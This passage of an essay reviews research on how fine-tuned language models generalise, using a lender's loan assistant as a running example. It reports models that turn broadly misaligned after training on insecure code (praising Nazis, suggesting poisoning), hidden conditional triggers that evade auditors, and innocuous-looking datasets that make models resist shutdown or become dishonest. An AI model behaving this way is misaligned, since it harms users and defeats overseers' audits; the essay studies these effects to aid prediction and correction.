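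The lender could use the same approach. In addition to corrected letters, it could train the assistant on its lending policy, with an explanation of why a low income matters and self-employment alone does not. It could also include conversations in which the assistant advises a loan officer who is unsure about a self-employed applicant. These conversations would not involve writing to applicants, just as Anthropic's advice data did not involve tempting the assistant to blackmail someone.

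OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports less encouraging results from training a model on documents about either well-behaved or badly behaved AI. The documents about bad behaviour made the model behave worse in situations close to those they described, but this effect tended to disappear after the model was trained to reason. In more realistic conversations and tasks, the choice of documents made no substantial difference. The two companies used different models, documents and tests, so their results don't contradict each other, but they suggest that a lender should not rely on policy documents alone.

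Anthropic's researchers have also become more cautious. In December 2026, seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. *Teaching Claude Why* found methods that generalise further than training on test-like cases, but Lindsey's remark suggests that they don't reliably generalise far enough.

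### Patterns that become conditional

A correction can also leave the unwanted pattern in place under certain conditions. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on a set of recipes in which 20% were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and 80% were harmless dishes without fish. The two kinds of recipe had the same form and differed in one obvious feature, so the harmless ones worked much like contrasting cases.

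The model did narrow its pattern. It gave no harmful answers to ordinary questions, such as what to do when bored on a road trip, so an auditor who asked only those questions would have found no harmful answers. But when the question was about a fishing trip instead, 8.7% of its answers were harmful. The model had learned from the contrasting cases to treat fish as a condition for bad behaviour, and it applied that condition well beyond recipes.

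Dubiński and colleagues found similar results with models trained on insecure code. The cue in each case was a detail that recalled the training data:

| Attempted correction | Harmful answers without the cue | Harmful answers with the cue |
|---|---|---|
| Mixing the insecure code with four times as many harmless conversations (GPT-4o) | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| Training on 10,000 harmless conversations afterwards (GPT-4o) | Close to zero | 0.4% |
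| Saying in the training prompts that the insecure code was for teaching (GPT-4.1) | Close to zero | 7.1% |

In the first two rows, the cue was an instruction to write the answer in a format used for computer code. In the third, it was a remark that the answer was for a class. Training on harmless conversations afterwards left much less of the problem than mixing them in, so the order of training may matter. Mixing in more harmless conversations did not always help. Dubiński and colleagues found that, on some questions, harmful answers with the cue were most common when insecure code made up a moderate share of the training data, and became rarer as that share rose further.

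Inoculation prompting can have the same effect, because a model may learn to show the unwanted trait only when a prompt resembles the instruction. Dubiński and colleagues used the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" to stop models from taking on the persona of Adolf Hitler. The models mostly avoided the persona without the instruction, but nearly all their answers gave Hitler's name when it was included again. Some models also gave his name when told never to adopt unexpected characters. Training a model on its own answers reduced such effects in some models but did not reliably remove them.

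People also keep old rules and remember exceptions to them, so a conditional pattern alone isn't evidence that models learn differently from people. But the conditions can be very odd. Suppose the old staff letters all responded to the lender's old application form, and the corrected examples all use a new one. The assistant could learn to encourage self-employed high earners who use the new form and keep discouraging those who use the old one. An auditor who tested it only with the new form would think the correction had fully worked.

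The lender can reduce this risk by making the corrections as similar as possible to the original training examples in everything but income and outcome, with the same forms, greetings and kinds of business. It can then test the repaired assistant on old and new forms, on applicants unlike any in the corrections, and on other tasks such as replies to complaints. These tests could still miss a condition that nobody thought of, but they would catch the most obvious ones.

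The lender must also decide which applicants to use for the corrections and how strongly to correct the assistant. In *Training for Alignment*, Gao and Wolitzky (2026) analyse this choice with a mathematical model of an agent that follows its training exactly in the trained cases and adjusts its general bias to fit. Suppose the assistant is eight points too strict with self-employed high earners, and its general bias moves a quarter of the way towards the strictness used in training. If the lender trains it on some cases with exactly the right strictness, it will still be six points too strict in the others. If the lender trains it to be four points too lenient, it will be only five points too strict in the others, but it will be too lenient in the trained cases. In many versions of the model, the best training over-corrects in this way.

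But this holds only if the agent's bias has a limited range of possible shapes. When the bias could have any shape, Gao and Wolitzky find that the lender gains nothing by choosing cases for their effect on other cases, and does best to train on the cases that matter most in themselves. Models that behave well on a road trip and badly on a fishing trip suggest that the range of shapes is wide. If the lender deliberately trained the assistant to be too lenient, the assistant might become too lenient with florists but stay as strict as ever with roofers.

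## Why fine-tuned models generalise in ways people do not expect

The lender would not need to repair the assistant if somebody foresaw the unwanted pattern before training. But experiments suggest that even experts who read the training data often cannot tell what a model will learn from it. Suppose the lender gives the auditor every staff letter, along with the application it answers, before fine-tuning. The auditor would see all the fine-tuning data rather than a handful of outputs, but might still not foresee the pattern.

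### Old names for birds

In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), Betley, Cocola and colleagues fine-tuned a model with three passes through 208 examples in which it answered with outdated names for birds. Afterwards, it also answered questions unrelated to birds as if it were still the 19th century. In *The Persona Selection Model* (2026), Marks, Lindsey and Olah mention an answer in which the model said the United States had 38 states, which was correct from 1876 to 1889.

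An auditor who read all 208 examples would find only bird names. They would probably predict that the model will use old names for birds, and perhaps for other animals.

Betley, Cocola and colleagues tentatively explain the result in terms of priors. The training examples fit a persona, or character, who belongs to the 19th century in every respect, but they also fit one who belongs to it only when the subject is birds. Both personas give the same answer to every training question, so the examples don't change their relative probability. If the general persona was 20 times as probable as the birds-only one after pretraining, it still is after 208 examples. The general persona probably was much more probable to begin with, because most people who used those bird names in writing lived in the 19th century and wrote about its politics and inventions too.

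The size principle, which favours smaller patterns, gives no reason to prefer the birds-only persona here, because the questions were not a random sample. The researchers chose to ask about birds, and the model only had to learn what to answer. An auditor who treats the questions as a random sample will expect a much narrower pattern than the model learns.

The staff letters are similarly ambiguous. They could come from a loan officer who worries about low and uneven incomes, or from one who thinks self-employed people are generally untrustworthy. Both officers would write the same letters to the applicants in the training data. They would answer a self-employed customer's complaint differently, but the training data contain no complaints.

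*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) reports a small test of whether pretraining determines how far a pattern spreads. Models learned artificial tasks, each with a normal and a deviant version. Researchers varied the share of deviant examples in pretraining, then fine-tuned the models on the deviant version of a single task. When that task was hard, a larger share made the deviant behaviour spread further. The spread rose from about 0.20 to 0.37, relative to the change in the trained task. When the task was easy, the share made little difference. The prior from pretraining therefore seems to matter, but perhaps not in every case.

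### Insecure code and the reason for it

The best-known example of unexpected generalisation is emergent misalignment, in which bad behaviour spreads beyond the narrow task a model was trained on. Inoculation prompting can reduce this spread. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) describes how Jan Betley and others at the nonprofit Truthful AI came across it. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for computer code, each followed by an answer with a security flaw. The data did not label the code as insecure.

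The fine-tuned model praised the Nazis, and when a user was fed up with their husband, it suggested baking him muffins laced with antifreeze. Its answers were clearly misaligned 20% of the time on a selection of questions and 5.9% of the time on a larger set. The original GPT-4o almost never gave such answers. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave them less often than the fine-tuned GPT-4o, and GPT-4o mini gave them only when researchers asked for code.

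As controls, the researchers also trained models on secure code and on insecure code that the user had requested for teaching. According to the summary in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), neither led to broad misalignment. In the second case, the request gave a harmless reason for the flawed code. Dubiński and colleagues later found that this protection can fail when a question resembles the training requests, but the control still shows that what a model learns from an answer depends on the reason for it.

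An auditor who reads only the staff's letters can miss the reasons behind them. For example, the staff may have discouraged some self-employed applicants because their files showed missed repayments on earlier loans. If the training data includes the letters but not the files, the assistant may learn to discourage self-employed applicants in general, which is a much harsher rule than the staff followed.

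One could try to predict the effect of fine-tuning on insecure code by asking who writes such code. Careless programmers far outnumber malicious ones, but this hardly matters over thousands of examples if malicious programmers leave security holes more often. Suppose that 1% of the programmers a model might imitate are malicious and 99% are careless, and that malicious ones leave a security hole in 90% of their answers and careless ones in 30%. After one flawed answer, the probability that the programmer is malicious is only about 3%. After five flawed answers from the same programmer it is 71%, and after ten it is 99.8%.

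But this calculation depends on the 30% figure. If 90% of the careless programmer's answers also have holes, no number of examples will raise the probability of malice. It would then have been reasonable to predict that the model would become incompetent but remain friendly. Somebody who already knows the result can easily choose a figure that makes it look inevitable. Training also can't literally work this way, because 6,000 examples would make the model either almost certainly malicious or almost certainly not, and the real model gave malicious answers only some of the time.

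### Whether experts can foresee the side effects

Betley told Quanta Magazine that the discovery was "a totally accidental finding". The researchers' surprise does not show that nobody could have predicted it. A better test of predictability is to show experts training data and ask what they expect.

*Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) describes a software search for sets of about 150 questions and answers that looked like ordinary training data but, when used for training, made a small model do something unrelated, such as resist being shut down. After a later round of checks, 6,575 datasets remained, covering eight kinds of behaviour. One of them contains everyday questions with no hint of distress, yet a model trained on it responds to criticism with repeated apologies.

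In the test, twenty-five machine-learning researchers each read several datasets and predicted which one of the eight behaviours each dataset would cause. Ye and colleagues excluded four people who missed a dataset with an obvious effect, leaving 168 predictions. Many datasets caused more than one of the behaviours, so a random guess would have been right 50% of the time. The researchers were right 63% of the time. When only the behaviour the search had aimed for counted as correct, they were right 21% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing.

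These experts saw only ten examples from each dataset unless they asked for more, which they did in about a third of cases, and they typically spent less than three minutes per dataset. The search had also favoured datasets whose effects AI systems failed to predict, so the effects of ordinary training data may be easier to predict. But surprises also happen in practice. Ye and colleagues cite a dataset that Anthropic used to teach Claude Opus 4.7 business skills, which turned out after the model's release to have made it more dishonest.

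An AI auditor, GPT-5.6 Sol, did better than the experts. It was right in 86% of the same trials and picked the intended behaviour in 57%. Much of this difference arose because it often answered "resisting shutdown", which 67% of the datasets happened to cause.

AI systems did much worse when Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, asked them whether a given dataset would noticeably increase a given failure, such as flattery or deception, in a given model. This question was harder because the systems could no longer pick the most likely behaviour from a list, and the right answer was often that nothing would change. On a test set with equal numbers of yes and no answers, GPT-5.6 Sol got 48.8% right and Claude Fable 5 got 51.0%, about what random guessing would get.

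Chen and colleagues got 69.7% by dividing the question into parts. An AI system read the dataset and rated how coherently the data pushed a model towards each of 16 failures. A simple statistical formula then combined four things: the rating for the failure in question, the highest rating for any failure, how common the failure was in earlier training runs, and how often the model already showed it. The formula relied almost entirely on the highest rating for any failure. So a human auditor reading staff letters might do better to ask how strongly the letters suggest bad character of any kind than to look for the particular fault that worries the lender.

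### Dry answers about economics

Emergent misalignment starts from flawed data, but Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, tested data that a reviewer would probably approve. They wrote 200 questions about economics and three sets of answers, one right-leaning, one left-leaning and one balanced, and fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4.1 on each set. The answers were written in dry academic prose, were factually defensible and stayed on economics.

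The right-leaning copy moved right on criminal justice, the environment and even everyday matters such as holidays and food, and the left-leaning copy moved left. Answers to questions with no political side, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing, hardly changed. When Graham and colleagues asked open questions about social groups ("What do you think about...?"), 28% of the right-leaning copy's answers contained extreme views, compared with none of the original model's.

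An auditor could have guessed which way the model's answers would move, because people with right-leaning views on taxes often have right-leaning views on crime, and the text that models learn from reflects this. Graham and colleagues also found a way to check such a guess without fine-tuning. They put five of the training examples into the original model's instructions, and its answers moved in the same direction as the fine-tuned copy's. But they moved much less, so an auditor relying on this check would not have expected the fine-tuned copy's extreme answers.

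Something besides ideology may also have changed. Graham and colleagues used two sets of 85 prompts, one probing for hard-right views and one for hard-left views, and had GPT-4.1 rate the answers from 0 (nothing extreme) to 1:

| Model | Hard-right prompts | Hard-left prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-4.1 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| Trained on right-leaning economics | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Trained on left-leaning economics | 0.17 | 0.37 |

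The copy trained on right-leaning answers also became more extreme on the hard-left prompts. Many of these prompts invite extreme answers, so the training may also have made both copies more willing to go along with whatever the user seemed to want. The balanced answers had the side effect of moving their copy somewhat to the right of the original. An auditor who compared the balanced answers with each other would see balance, but the model started further left.

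### Measuring spillover

These experiments each follow one trait outwards from one kind of data. In October 2026, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, looked for general rules by measuring how 24 traits affect one another. The traits included cooperation, spitefulness, risk-taking and claiming to be sentient. Hunter and colleagues tried four ways of inducing each one:

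1. An instruction to show the trait.
2. Eight examples of the trait placed in the prompt, with no training.
3. Fine-tuning on 50 examples of the trait.
4. Reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out answers and training strengthens those that another AI system rates as showing more of the trait.

They used two versions of a fairly small model, Qwen3.5-9B, and the larger Nemotron-3-Super-120B, although not every method suited every model. After inducing one trait, they measured all the others. Any change in a trait they had not targeted is spillover. For an induced trait A and another trait B, they define it as

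S(A → B) = z(B after inducing A) − z(B before)

The calculation of z starts with an AI judge scoring the model's answer to each test question from 0 to 100 for trait B. Each score s becomes a fraction q = (s + 0.5) / 101, and then ln(q / (1 − q)). This transformation stretches the ends of the scale, because a model that already shows a trait strongly has less room to show more of it. A rise from 50 to 60 adds 0.40, while a rise from 85 to 95 adds 1.15. z is the average of the transformed scores over all questions, divided by a measure of how much the values for that trait usually vary.

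On average, the spillover onto another trait was about a quarter as large as the change in the trait they were inducing. Hunter and colleagues then tested how well various forecasts ranked the spillovers from fine-tuning. A correlation of 1 would mean a perfect ranking, and 0 would mean the forecast was no help:

| Basis of the forecast | Correlation with fine-tuning spillover |
|---|---|
| The same fine-tuning on the other models | 0.71 |
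| An instruction to show the trait, on the same model | 0.58 |
| The average effect of training the same model on other traits | 0.58 |
| Reinforcement learning on the same model | 0.42 |
| Claude Opus 5.5's best forecasts | about 0.35 |
| Fine-tuning on data meant to show no particular trait | 0.34 |
| Correlations between similar traits in people | 0.32 |
| The models' forecasts about themselves | 0.24 |
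| The spillover in the opposite direction, from B to A | 0.18 |

The four best forecasts all came from measuring how models changed, although two other forecasts based on measurements did no better than those Claude Opus 5.5 made by reasoning about the traits. Claude could read the definitions of the traits and the test questions. It made separate forecasts under several theories of how models generalise, but none of the theories clearly improved on using no theory.

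The third row suggests why reading the training data is such a poor guide. Assuming that a model would change as it usually does, whatever trait it was learning, gave better forecasts than Claude's. Hunter and colleagues call this usual change drift. In Qwen3.5-9B, the average fine-tuning run made the model show less care for the user and refuse fewer harmful requests, and moved it back towards the version that had not yet been trained as an assistant. Fine-tuning on almost any data produced much of this effect, so an auditor who searched the training examples for signs of callousness would not find the cause there.

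### When human psychology predicts the wrong direction

Psychologists have studied which traits tend to occur together in people. Narcissistic people, for instance, tend to want power and to score low on honesty and humility. Hunter and colleagues matched model traits with their nearest human equivalents and had Claude use the correlations between these to predict how training a model on one trait would change its other traits. The predictions had some success. Training a model to be honest and humble lowered its narcissism by 0.59, close to the predicted 0.60. But training a model to be narcissistic lowered its honesty and humility by only 0.08, when the prediction was again 0.60. The effect of one trait on another in a model can differ by direction, and a correlation cannot predict this because it is the same in both directions.

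Fine-tuning models on cooperative answers made them less agreeable (−0.52) and less caring towards the user (−0.52). This was the opposite of the prediction, since in people cooperativeness goes with being agreeable and caring about others. The models also became more inclined to punish (+0.62) and more willing to help with harmful requests (+0.84). An auditor who read 50 friendly examples of cooperation would have had no reason to expect these changes.

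Drift probably accounts for some of the result. Training Qwen3.5-9B on other traits also made it less caring and more willing to help with harm, so part of the result may have little to do with cooperation. The auditor still has to predict what the model will do, whatever the cause.

Hunter and colleagues ran each combination of trait, method and model only once, and two of the three models were small. Claude also had to supply many of the numbers behind the predictions from human psychology, so a psychologist might have made better predictions from the same research.

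### The persona selection model

Marks and colleagues at Anthropic offer a theory that would make many of these results less surprising. In their persona selection model, a language model learns to imitate many characters during pretraining, because predicting text requires predicting what real and fictional people will say. Later training refines one of these characters, the Assistant, which users mostly interact with. Under this theory, training on a question and answer makes the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give that answer to that question, so one can predict the effect of the training by asking what that character would be like.

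This gives simple explanations for several of the results so far. Someone who uses old bird names is probably from the 19th century. Someone who slips security holes into a stranger's code may well be malicious, but someone who writes the same code for a class is a helpful teacher. Inoculation prompting works for the same reason. Marks and colleagues compare it to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches the child to act rather than to bully.

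The theory would also preserve part of the comparison with human learning. The fourth premise was that the model, like a person, draws a schema from its examples. On this theory, fine-tuning involves little schema induction. The model formed its schemas of people in pretraining, and the new examples mainly affect which of them it uses, which is closer to what Piaget called assimilation.

Auditors also have schemas of people, formed in the same world that the pretraining text describes. People often go wrong when they assume that an AI system's abilities are related to each other as a person's are, but the same assumption may work better for its character traits. The loan auditor could read the staff letters and ask what kind of person would write them. If the answer is somebody who looks down on the self-employed, the auditor should check how the assistant treats them in complaints and appointments,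 even though every training example is about a loan.

Evidence from inside models supports the theory. Marks and colleagues describe how OpenAI, studying GPT-4o, found a pattern of internal activity that became stronger in models with emergent misalignment. The same pattern appears when the model processes quotations from morally questionable characters. Artificially strengthening the pattern produced more misaligned answers, and weakening it produced fewer. Training on bad data therefore seems to have strengthened a character type that the model had already learned.

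A related theory may explain why some bad behaviour spreads further than the rest. According to *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), a model can have a different persona for each context, and what it learns in one context spreads more widely if the persona there is close to its default one. Researchers tested this by first training a model to respond under a special prompt as it normally would without the prompt, and then teaching it bad behaviour under that prompt. In all nine conditions, the behaviour spread more widely than it did without the first step. With a prompt that cast the model as a competitor, for example, a measure of how much the behaviour was confined to that context fell from 34.6 points to 2.0.

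### Results that count against its strong form

Marks and colleagues leave open how much the theory explains and describe a range of views. In one, the underlying model is only an engine that runs the Assistant, and any goals in its behaviour are the Assistant's. In another, the model has goals of its own and wears the Assistant as a mask. They also discuss a particularly strict view, that fine-tuning only updates the model's beliefs about which character it is playing, much as in the calculation about careless programmers. They consider this somewhat too strong. If the first view or the strict one were right, someone who understood the Assistant's character would seldom be surprised by its behaviour.

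Hunter and colleagues found that the method of training matters a good deal, whereas the theory implies that it should matter little as long as it brings out the same trait. Spillovers were more similar between different models given the same fine-tuning (a correlation of 0.71) than between fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on the same model (0.42). A defender of the theory could reply that the written examples used for fine-tuning reveal more about a character than the one trait they were meant to show. Hunter and colleagues accept that this was true of their examples, but still conclude that the theory points in the right direction and is far from complete.

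Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue more directly against the idea that bad data turns a model into an evil character, which would presumably be evil about everything. They used the original model's activations to measure how similar various questions were to the training data. They then trained models on harmful data and had another AI system rate how evil the answers were. The further a question was from the training data, the less evil the answer tended to be, with an average correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset.

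For comparison, the researchers told the original models to act evil. The correlation between distance and evil was close to zero on average (−0.08), but it ranged from −0.66 for one model to +0.69 for another, so the instruction did not consistently make answers more or less evil as distance increased. The comparison does not rule out a weaker persona theory, in which training strengthens a bad character that appears mostly when a question resembles the training data.

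The form of the data also mattered. Li and colleagues rewrote bad advice as code and insecure code as advice, keeping the content the same. Models trained on code became less misaligned than models trained on advice, by 52.5% on average. Perhaps a conversation reveals more about a character than a few lines of code do. Few auditors would think to check the format of the examples before judging how dangerous they are.

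Other studies suggest that the changes are less orderly than a switch between characters. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports on models that answered the same questions several times while playing the same character. A measure of the answers' consistency fell by 75% on average after training on insecure code. It also fell by 60% after training on secure code, so fine-tuning itself caused much of the instability. However, training on insecure code more often changed which answer the model gave, while training on secure code mostly shifted an answer slightly.

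The effect also varies across models. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), models that behaved better before training on insecure code tended to get worse afterwards, and earlier work had found no effect in one 32-billion-parameter model. Surface features of the data can be misleading too. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to correct a misaligned model almost at once, but much of this apparent correction depended on the length of the answers in the training data. When the researchers evened out the lengths, the correction was slower, and models could go back and forth between good and bad behaviour.

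### Predicting the spread by measuring it

Spread to new subjects can still be fairly regular, even if it is hard to foresee by reading. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five models on unsafe advice about one subject, such as medicine, and measured how often they gave unsafe advice about others, such as do-it-yourself repairs. They varied the amount of data, the length of training and other settings. For each pair of subjects, the results from all the models fell close to a single line:

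Φ⁻¹(rate in the new subject) ≈ α + β × Φ⁻¹(rate in the trained subject)

Φ⁻¹ is a standard function that spreads out rates near 0% and 100%, much like the transformation in the spillover measure. The slope β describes how strongly the behaviour carries over, and α sets the overall level.

Suppose the lender has found from earlier training runs that α is −0.5 and β is 0.8 for predicting replies to complaints from loan letters. If the assistant is unfair to self-employed people in 50% of its loan letters, Φ⁻¹ of that rate is 0, and the formula predicts unfair replies to about 31% of their complaints. If the rate in the letters is 84%, Φ⁻¹ is about 1, and the prediction for complaints is about 62%. The auditor can therefore estimate how common a problem is in one task from its frequency in another, without a theory of the assistant's character.

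The method is less reliable for a model that was not used to find the line. When Mukherjee and colleagues left out each model in turn and predicted its results from the others, the line typically explained about 67% of the variation in unsafe advice and 94% in flattery. The method also requires someone to have measured the right pair of tasks beforehand, so an auditor who never thought to test appointments will have no line for them.

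Most changes to the training settings moved a model along the line, so they reduced the spread only by weakening what it learned in the trained subject. However, a language model processes text through a series of layers, and training only the last three usually gave a flatter line for unsafe advice than training only the first three. For the step from medicine to do-it-yourself repairs, the slope was 0.37 with the last three layers and 0.63 with the first three. Flattery, however, spread to new subjects almost completely whichever layers the researchers trained.

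If the lender has no earlier training runs, it could first fine-tune a smaller, cheaper model on the staff letters and test that model on loans, complaints and appointments. The high correlation between models in Hunter and colleagues' study supports this, as do Ye and colleagues' results. Ye and colleagues used one small model to find datasets with side effects, and 72% of those datasets had the same side effect on all five of the other models they tried. The figure was only 53% for datasets whose effects no AI auditor had predicted, so a trial on a small model is less dependable for side effects that an auditor is likely to miss when reading the data.

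## Where a vast unlabelled corpus breaks the comparison with human learning

The children in the museum saw two model buildings, and Winston's program saw a few block structures that a teacher had labelled. A language model learns from billions or trillions of examples that nobody labelled. This difference mainly casts doubt on the fourth premise, that the model is the same kind of learner as a person, but it also makes auditing somewhat harder.

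### Learning without a teacher

Pretraining text has no labels like the ones Winston's program got. An article about a florist who missed a loan repayment doesn't come with a note that most florists repay their loans.

Children learn much of their language without labels, though. A child who knows that English past tenses usually end in "-ed" may say "goed", an error called overregularisation. *Overregularization in language acquisition* (1992) analysed 11,521 irregular past tenses in the speech of 83 children and found a median error rate of only 2.5%. Children were less likely to get a verb wrong the more often their parents used its irregular form.

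Correction can't fully explain how children learn to avoid errors like "hitted", though parents do sometimes reply with "hit". *How Do Children Restrict Their Linguistic Generalizations?* points out that adults reject "The funny clown chuckled Lisa", although few of them can ever have made that mistake and been corrected. They also reject the same construction with an invented verb they have only just learned.

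Linguists have proposed two ways in which correct sentences could count against an error like "Tom laughed me". Under entrenchment, every familiar use of "laugh" makes an unfamiliar one less acceptable. Under statistical preemption, only sentences with nearly the same meaning count, such as "Tom made me laugh". In an example from *The Scope of Usage-Based Theory*, a child who keeps hearing "I filled the cup with water" infers that "I filled water into the cup" is not an option.

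The evidence on people is divided. In *Preemption versus Entrenchment* (Ambridge, Bidgood and colleagues, 2015), 216 children and young adults rated errors such as "Daddy giggled the baby", and their ratings supported entrenchment but not preemption. Five later experiments with artificial languages all supported preemption.

Ramscar, Dye and McCauley (2013), in *Error and expectation in language learning*, explain how children could correct "mouses" simply by expecting one word and hearing another. They use a learning rule from research on animals, in which each cue that is present changes its link to an outcome by

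learning rate × (what happened − what the learner expected)

"What happened" is 1 if the outcome occurred and 0 if it did not. Suppose a child sees several mice and expects a word ending in "-s" with a strength of 0.5, because most words for several things end that way. She hears "mice" instead. If the learning rate is 0.1, the link between each cue present and "-s" weakens by 0.05. When she later sees several rats or dolls and hears the "-s" ending, this restores the link between "several things" and "-s", but not the link between "several mice" and "-s". Eventually she stops expecting an "-s" when she sees several mice.

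This account led to the odd prediction that practice with regular plurals would increase errors like "mouses" in younger children and reduce them in older ones. Ramscar and colleagues tested it with a memory game about pictures of rats, dolls and other things with regular plurals. After the game, six-year-olds' errors on six irregular plurals fell from 2.25 to 1.5, while four-year-olds' errors rose from 2.54 to 3.27. Errors hardly changed among children who played the game with colours instead. Both changes were smaller than one plural out of six, but the older children improved without hearing any irregular plurals in the game.

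Pretraining gives a language model a similar contrast at every word. The model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and these add up to 1, so one word can become more probable only at the expense of others. Suppose that after "The cat chased three" the model gives "mouses" a probability of 0.3 and "mice" 0.2, and the text continues with "mice". In the standard method, training pushes each word's score by an amount proportional to

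(1 if the word came next, 0 if it did not) − the probability the model gave it

The push on "mice" is +0.8 and on "mouses" −0.3. A word with a probability of 0.01 gets a push of only −0.01. No label marks "mouses" as wrong, but it gets the largest downward push because the model gave it the highest probability.

Learning by prediction can replace a teacher only when the text is right. A child who learns to expect what adults say will end up talking like an adult, which is the goal, but a model that learns to expect what people write may pick up attitudes its developers don't want. If people online often describe the self-employed as bad risks, training a model to predict their words will strengthen that pattern in the model.

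The model also has to make a wrong prediction before training can correct it. If the staff letters include encouraging ones to self-employed people on high incomes, an assistant that follows pattern (b) will predict the wrong words and adjust. If no such person applied while the staff were writing, (a) and (b) predict the same words in every letter. The model that learned old bird names had the same problem.

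### Whether models learn from what people leave unsaid

Two studies from 2026 disagree about whether language models show preemption. *Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) compared verbs that have one clear rival construction with equally common verbs that have none. "Donate" has a rival because people say "donated the books to the library" instead of "donated the library the books". In the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2, the unusual form was about a fifth as probable per word as the usual one for verbs with a rival, and about half as probable for the others. Entrenchment alone would not predict this difference, because the two groups of verbs were equally common. Guo and colleagues also shifted the models' behaviour in the expected direction by fine-tuning them on different amounts of the rival form.

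Wang, Shi and Misra (2026), in *Disentangling Statistical Preemption from Entrenchment in Language Models' Avoidance of Overgeneralization*, object to measuring the gap in probability between two forms. If a researcher removes "made me laugh" from the training data, that phrase becomes less probable and the gap shrinks, even if "laughed me" is no more probable than before. They therefore measured only the probability of the error, "laughed me".

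Wang and colleagues trained small models from scratch on 26 million words of conversation between children and caregivers. For each of six verbs, some models never saw sentences like "Tom made me laugh", and others lost the same number of other sentences containing the verb. Preemption predicts that the models that never saw "made me laugh" should assign a higher probability to "laughed me" than the others do. For most of the verbs, they assigned it a lower one. The models seem to have treated "made me laugh" as evidence for "laughed me", perhaps because verbs like "boil" appear in both constructions ("She boiled the water", "She got the water to boil"). When the researchers removed sentences like "Tom made me laugh" for all verbs at once, they found a weak effect in the direction preemption predicts.

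All the models had learned to avoid "laughed me" to some extent, so they can restrict a pattern without a teacher. But a sentence that teaches people to avoid an alternative form may lead a model to treat the two forms as alike. These models had only 115 million parameters, and Wang and colleagues accept that larger ones might behave differently. Until somebody tests this, the lender should not assume that a correct letter in one case will make a wrong letter in a neighbouring case less likely.

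Children may not narrow their rules as much as they seem to, either. *Overregularization in language acquisition* proposes that a child keeps the "-ed" rule as broad as ever and recovers from errors by getting better at remembering exceptions. On this account, remembering "went" blocks the rule, and the child says "goed" when memory fails. A corrected assistant could likewise keep its old pattern and learn exceptions to it.

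### Tracing a pattern to its documents

A psychologist who teaches people a category in a laboratory knows every example those people saw. But nobody can read a whole pretraining corpus, so an auditor can't look up which examples taught the assistant to distrust the self-employed.

Training-data attribution tries to find the relevant documents automatically. It estimates how an output would change if a document had been missing from the training data, or had counted for more or less. Retraining the model without the document would answer this directly, but it costs far too much to repeat for every document. Influence functions, one of the most widely studied methods, estimate the answer from the finished model. For a discouraging letter to the florist, the calculation would go like this:

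1. Work out which small changes to the model's connection strengths would make the letter more probable.
2. Work out which small changes would make a given training document more probable.
3. Compare the two lists. If they largely agree, training on the document probably helped to produce the letter.
4. Adjust for how firmly the rest of the training data holds each connection in place.

In symbols, the influence of the document on the letter is roughly proportional to

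g(letter) · H⁻¹ g(document)

Here each g is one of the lists of changes, and H is a table that describes the curvature of the training error as the connections change. A model with a billion connections would need a table with a billion billion entries, so researchers use approximations, some of which now work on large language models.

These approximations are hard to check. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) describes a common test, in which researchers retrain a model on many random subsets of the data and see whether the influence scores predict the retrained models' outputs. The test is practical mainly for small models. BM25, a simpler, standard text-search formula that ranks documents by the words they share with a query, has beaten influence-type methods on some benchmarks and lost to them on others.

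*Under the Influence* (2026), the first systematic evaluation of influence functions on language model pretraining, found that the functions pick out documents that are relevant on average but do not always have the property the researcher is interested in. An auditor who asks which training documents influenced the florist's letter might get articles about flower shops, or polite refusals of other kinds. According to *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026), several recent studies also found that influence estimates can correspond only weakly to the actual effects of removing or reweighting the data.

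Better estimates would not help when a pattern comes from small effects spread across the whole corpus. Suppose ten million documents each make the assistant very slightly more suspicious of self-employed people, all by about the same amount. The 100 documents with the highest scores would then account for about one part in 100,000 of the effect. The software would still list them, and an auditor who compared them would probably find something they had in common. It might be flower shops, since the method looks for documents that resemble the letter in some way. The people who described photos of a model's mistakes were misled in much the same way when an algorithm had already selected the photos for similarity.

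Reading the documents would not settle the question even if somebody had the time, because harmless-looking data can still mislead a model, as Balcells Obeso and colleagues showed in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (October 2026).

These differences separate models from people less sharply than they first appear to. Psychologists can't list the dogs that gave a child her idea of a dog, either. They find out what she has learned by showing her new animals, and an auditor can test a model with new applications in the same way. Models are easier to study in one respect, because researchers can change the training data and retrain them. Wang and colleagues could remove every instance of "made me laugh" from a model's training data and start again, which is impossible with a child. The lender could similarly retrain the assistant with some of the staff letters left out, but it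 could not leave out ten million web pages.

### The same examples, different conclusions

The comparison would face a more serious problem if people and models drew different conclusions from the same few examples. Bazigaran and Sohn (2025), in *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models*, tested this with Tenenbaum's number game. They gave 255 sets of one to four numbers to OpenAI's o1-mini and asked which other numbers from 1 to 100 belonged with each set. People had already judged the same sets in an earlier study.

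After one example, people spread their guesses over nearby numbers and over rules such as "multiples of five", while the model mostly accepted only the number it had seen. With more examples, the model's answers came closer to those of Tenenbaum's Bayesian model, and by four examples they were about as close as people's.

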